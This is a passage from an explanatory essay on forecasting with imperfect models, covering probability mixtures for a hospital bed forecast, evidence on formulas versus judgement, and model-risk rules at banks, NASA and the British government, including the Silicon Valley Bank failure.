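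Thompson and Smith also warn against adding the missing mechanism to a model after every surprise. A central bank that adds a financial sector to its model after a banking crisis has fixed that omission, but it may know nothing about the one that will cause the next surprise. They suggest asking what the modelling team would do with a hundred times its resources. If the team would build a better model instead of refining the current one's probabilities, it doubts those probabilities.

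A forecaster who keeps a model only for exploration should not take a date or a probability from it. The 17-month takeoff calculation is useful for exploration because it describes what would follow if computing power did not limit research.

An organisation that drops a model still has to decide what to do. Thompson and Smith recommend that humanitarian organisations without a useful forecast base their decision on social, economic and practical considerations. They add that it can help to find that a complex model does no better than a simple one, because this gives people a reason to stop waiting for more research when delay is harmful.

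### Widening an interval

Suppose a hospital's epidemic model forecasts that patients will need 400 beds a month from now, with a 90 percent interval from 300 to 500. The model assumes that people will keep avoiding crowds, but the hospital's forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that they will stop. If they stop, the forecaster would expect patients to need about 700 beds, with a 90 percent interval from 400 to 1,000.

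A *mixture* combines the two distributions, weighting each by the probability of its case. For any outcome,

probability = (1 − q) × probability under the model + q × probability if the assumption fails

where q is the probability that the assumption fails, here 0.2. If both distributions are bell curves, the model gives a 5 percent chance that patients will need more than 500 beds, and the second distribution gives 86 percent. The mixture gives

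0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 86 ≈ 21 percent

The 90 percent interval of the mixture runs from 305 to 823 beds. Its lower end has hardly moved, because a return to crowds would not reduce the need for beds. Doubling the width of the model's interval, to between 200 and 600, would also have given a 21 percent chance of needing more than 500 beds. But it would have raised the chance of needing fewer than 300 to 21 percent for no reason, and it would have put the chance of needing more than 800 at about 1 in 2,000 instead of 6 percent.

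Planning for the top of the model's own interval may not be cautious. Under the mixture, a hospital that prepares those 500 beds has a 21 percent chance of running out. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned banks that an extreme point on a distribution is not conservative if the distribution is wrong. They wanted anyone who called an output conservative to define and measure the conservatism. When engineers called the model used for Columbia conservative, nobody had done this for large debris.

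The 20 percent and the second distribution are both guesses. The table shows how much they matter.

| Chance that the assumption fails | Beds needed if it fails (90% interval) | Mixture's 90% interval | Chance of needing more than 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Not applicable | 300 to 500 | 5% |
| 10% | 400 to 1,000 | 302 to 700 | 13% |
| 20% | 400 to 1,000 | 305 to 823 | 21% |
| 40% | 400 to 1,000 | 311 to 910 | 38% |
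| 20% | 400 to 1,600 | 303 to 1,246 | 22% |

In the last row, the second distribution is centred on 1,000 beds instead of 700. This adds more than 400 beds to the top of the interval but barely changes the chance of needing more than 500. A manager deciding only whether 500 beds are enough can ignore the disagreement about the second distribution and should concentrate on the probability that the assumption fails. Someone deciding how large a field hospital to build needs to consider both that probability and the disagreement about the second distribution.

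The calculation also arbitrarily treats the assumption as either holding or failing, though people might return to crowds partly, or only in some districts. And the mixture covers only one assumption. If a forecast depends on three assumptions, each with an independent 20 percent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 49 percent. The model's interval then gets only about half the weight, and the guesses get the rest. In that case, a forecaster may do better to use the model for exploration.

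The climate panel gave a 90 percent model range only a two-in-three chance of containing the real temperature, and this adjustment can also be read as a mixture. If the range would contain the temperature 90 percent of the time when the models are adequate, and never when they are not, the experts put the chance of inadequacy at about 26 percent. If the range would sometimes contain the temperature even when the models are inadequate, the experts must have put that chance higher.

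Thompson and Smith doubt that probabilities of this kind can be made rigorous. An uncertain number, such as a growth rate, has a definite set of possible values, but nobody knows how to spread probability over all the equations a model might have had. A surprise nobody has imagined is missing from the second distribution as well as the first. Thompson and Smith still favour stating a judgement, and note that structured procedures exist for getting one from experts. In Roger Cooke's procedure, experts first answer questions to which the organiser knows the answers, and the judgements of those who do well get more weight.

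### Models and unaided judgement

If the 20 percent is a guess, guessing the number of beds directly would be quicker, but it would hide the forecaster's assumptions about crowds and perhaps about how long patients stay. With the mixture, a colleague who thinks the chance of failure is 40 percent can change one number and get 38 percent instead of 21. The AI 2027 forecasters defended their modelling on similar grounds, arguing that people who reject a model still act on some view of the future.

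Formulas have also often predicted as well as people or better. In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and his colleagues reviewed 136 studies, mostly from medicine and psychology, that compared a formula's predictions with those of trained professionals. The formula was clearly better in 63 studies and the professionals in 8, with little difference in the other 65. Most of these predictions concerned cases like those used to build the formula, so the review gives only limited support for using a formula in new conditions.

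The psychologist Paul Meehl, who began this line of research in the 1950s, described when a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, but someone knows he has just broken his leg. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare in the data, but they plainly matter. Forecasters in new conditions face the same problem whenever they know of something the model leaves out. However, people think they have found such an exception more often than they really have.

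The best data on adjusting a model's forecast by judgment come from companies that forecast demand for their products. A computer usually makes the first forecast and a planner then adjusts it. In 2009 Robert Fildes and three colleagues published a study of more than 60,000 such forecasts from four companies. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy at three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help most, probably because planners made them when they knew something specific, such as an upcoming promotion. Small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

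These results favor making a few large adjustments, each with a stated reason, over making small ones constantly. They are also consistent with Lucas's observation that the forecasters who ran the Wharton model improved on its equations. But someone who adjusts a forecast of AI takeoff won't learn within weeks whether the adjustment worked, as planners do.

The Federal Reserve and OCC advised banks to record each time someone overrode a model, with the reason and the result. If people override a model often, or if their changes consistently improve its forecasts, they know something that the modeller should probably add to the equations.

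A serious argument on the other side is that an equation can make a guess look like a measurement. "A 21 percent chance of needing more than 500 beds" sounds like a research result, although it comes mainly from one person's view that there was a 20 percent chance of crowds returning. Thompson and Smith complain that modellers make this worse by using the same name for a quantity in the model and the quantity in the world, so that a reader can't tell which one a forecast is about. They also contrast climate scientists, who treat the spread of their models' results as guidance and then add a judgement, with economists, who tend to present the spread itself as the probabilities.

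Reporting the range of answers helps. The hospital's forecaster could say that the chance of needing more than 500 beds is between 13 and 38 percent, depending mostly on whether people return to crowds. That would be less impressive than a single number, but the manager would know what to watch. Visible assumptions are an advantage only if someone examines them, so a forecaster who expects readers to look only at the final number has less reason to prefer a model.

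### Simple and complex models

When several models are available, a forecaster has some reason to start with the simplest. In 2015 Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong reviewed 32 papers that compared simple forecasting methods with complex ones. They counted a method as simple if the people using a forecast could understand how it was made. In the 25 papers that allowed a numerical comparison, complexity raised the average error by 27 percent. Green and Armstrong had long argued for simple methods, however, and the comparisons depended on what they counted as complex.

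The results of a large forecasting competition in 2018, the fourth organised by Spyros Makridakis, were more favourable to complex methods. Teams forecast 100,000 data series, such as sales and economic statistics, without knowing the outcomes. The winner combined a standard statistical method with a neural network and was nearly 10 percent more accurate than a benchmark that averaged three simple methods. But none of the six entries that used only machine learning beat that benchmark. Combinations of methods generally did well, presumably because some of their errors cancelled out.

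Combining models helps less when they share an assumption. If every epidemic model in an average assumes that people will avoid crowds, all of their forecasts will be too low when people stop. Thompson and Smith go further and say it isn't clear why a collection of imperfect models should represent the probabilities of real outcomes at all. This matters most in climate-like tasks.

They think that where a forecaster has to rely on judgement, models of moderate complexity will probably be the most informative, because people can see their limits. In a very complex model, small changes can interact so strongly that adding a realistic detail makes the forecast worse. But a simple model can also fail when conditions change. A forecast made in 1970 by extending the flat temperature trend would have been wrong.

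### Rules for banks

Forecasters working alone can skip a check when the deadline is close or they like the answer. Large organisations try to prevent this by assigning the check to someone else. The 2011 guidance for American banks, SR 11-7, relied on *effective challenge*, meaning criticism from people with the technical skill to find a model's faults, enough influence to get the model changed, and no stake in the result. In general, whoever validated a model should not have built or used it.

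The Federal Reserve and OCC expected banks to validate a model before first using it and to review it at least once a year. They were especially concerned about the use of models outside the environment they were designed for. A bank could do this deliberately, when it entered a new market, or without noticing, as its customers changed their behaviour. If a bank lacked the data to validate a model for a new use, it had to tell the people relying on the results and find other ways to limit the damage from an error.

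On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the idea of effective challenge and still recommends further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose. But it is looser in several ways. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it lets the frequency of validation vary from model to model instead of setting a yearly minimum. It also gives more weight to the rigour of a review than to the reviewers' place in the organisation.

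Under the 2026 guidance, supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, though they can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations. A forecaster outside banking would be unwise to copy that exclusion, because the one-line calculation for the two-bond security depends entirely on an assumption about correlation.

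The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes as novel and rapidly evolving. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the OCC issued a separate framework for them on 4 November 2026. The framework creates no new requirements. It helps examiners assess, among other things, what a bank lets an AI system do and whether the bank can stop it.

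It is hard to show that such guidance works, because the agencies applied the 2011 version to all the banks they supervised, leaving no comparable group without it. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows at least that a bank can neglect the checks while guidance is in force.

The bank held long-term securities that would lose value if interest rates rose. One of its models estimated how a change in rates would affect the bank's long-run value, and for years the results had exceeded the bank's own limits. In April 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, managers responded by assuming that customers would leave their deposits in the bank for longer. Longer-lasting deposits better match long-term securities, so the modelled risk fell even though the bank had not reduced its actual risk. The assumption had little support, because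 the bank had little historical data, its deposits had grown recently, and rising rates give customers a reason to move their money sooner.

Managers did something similar with a second model, which estimated how much cash the bank would need in a crisis. At the end of August 2022 it showed a shortfall of roughly $18 billion over 30 days. In October the managers changed two of its methods, which lowered the estimated need by about $13 billion. The model also assumed that much of the money customers withdrew in a crisis would leave after the first 30 days. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* reports that customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and that the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

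Both models had shown a problem before the managers changed them, which supports using imperfect models. But the bank didn't compare its interest-rate model's predictions with outcomes or have an adequate independent group to challenge the new assumption, though the 2011 guidance called for both. Federal Reserve examiners noticed weaknesses in the bank's handling of interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding until November 2022. The case is therefore better evidence of weak enforcement than of a fault in the checks. The 2026 guidance relies more on banks' willingness to do these checks.

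### NASA and the British government

NASA wrote its standard for models because of the Columbia accident. After the accident report, the head of the agency appointed a group, the Diaz Team, to work out which findings applied to the whole of NASA. The team published its proposals in *A Renewed Commitment to Excellence* (2004), and *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* (Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues) traces the standard to one of them. *The NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* (Steele, 2007) explains that the standard differs from ordinary software standards by concentrating on how engineers report a model's results and how credible they judge those results to be.

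The current version of NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) separates the assessment of a model's capability from the assessment of its results, so a model can be judged well built even if a particular answer from it is unreliable. Each project sets the criteria a model has to meet, but a technical authority must approve them. A project therefore can't weaken the criteria on its own to suit a model it already has.

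*What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a guide by the software company Validas, counts 43 mandatory requirements in the standard and describes a scale for rating evidence from 0 (insufficient) to 4. A model reaches level 4 for validation only if all its outputs compare well with data from the real system. Crater, which had been tested only on small debris, could not have earned that score for Columbia's foam. In 2026 NASA added an appendix on use statements to its handbook for applying the standard.

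Accidents are too rare for NASA's safety record to easily show whether the standard prevents them. The agency lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Even if nothing had improved, it would have a 47 percent chance of flying 50 more missions without a loss. A better test would be to count how often reviewers using the standard stopped or restricted a model's use, and then check whether they were right.

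Britain's rules also followed a failure. In 2012 the Department for Transport cancelled its award of the West Coast rail franchise after finding errors in how it had assessed the bids. Officials had used a model built for another purpose to work out how much financial backing each bidder should provide, and had mistaken the model's inflation-adjusted figures for cash amounts. The Treasury reviewed models across government, and in 2015 it published the *Aqua Book*, a guide to checking official analysis.

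The *Aqua Book* divides the work among several people. The official who commissions an analysis has to explain what decision it is for. The analyst builds and tests the model and reports its uncertainty, and an assurer who did not do the analysis confirms that the testing was sufficient. A named senior official is responsible for each model that important decisions depend on. In 2022 the National Audit Office, which examines government spending, found that departments had made progress but that many still paid too little attention to uncertainty. This finding concerns whether departments follow the guide, so it is only indirect evidence about whether doing so leads to better decisions.

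### What to record

An individual forecaster can copy the most useful part of these systems by writing a short record before anyone acts on the forecast. A record for the hospital might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forecast | 305 to 823 beds in a month's time (90% interval); 300 to 500 from the model alone |
| Decision | Whether to prepare more than 500 beds |
| Load-bearing assumption | People go on avoiding crowds; 20% chance that they stop, in the forecaster's judgement |
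| Tested range | Forecasts up to two weeks ahead, in weeks when people avoided crowds |
| Warning signs | Bus and train journeys rise by a fifth in a week, or demand for beds exceeds the model's interval on two days running |
| Review | In two weeks, or at the first warning sign, by a named colleague who did not build the model |

The manager can see from the entry for the tested range that a forecast a month ahead is an extrapolation. The warning signs are what Dewar calls signposts. The forecaster should set thresholds for them in advance, because it is easy to explain away a rise in bus journeys once it has happened. Keeping the model's own interval beside the adjusted one lets people check later whether the adjustment helped.

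A forecast many years ahead has to be reviewed before its outcome is known. The Federal Reserve and OCC advised banks to supplement the eventual comparison of forecast and outcome with early measures of performance, starting soon after a model comes into use. A forecaster who extends a curve to predict that AI systems will complete month-long tasks two years from now could also write down the task length that the curve gives for six months from now.

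The record should also keep old versions. When someone changes an assumption, the record should show the reason, the date, and the forecast under both the old and new assumptions. At Silicon Valley Bank, such a record would have shown the modelled risk falling in April 2022 while the bank's securities stayed the same.
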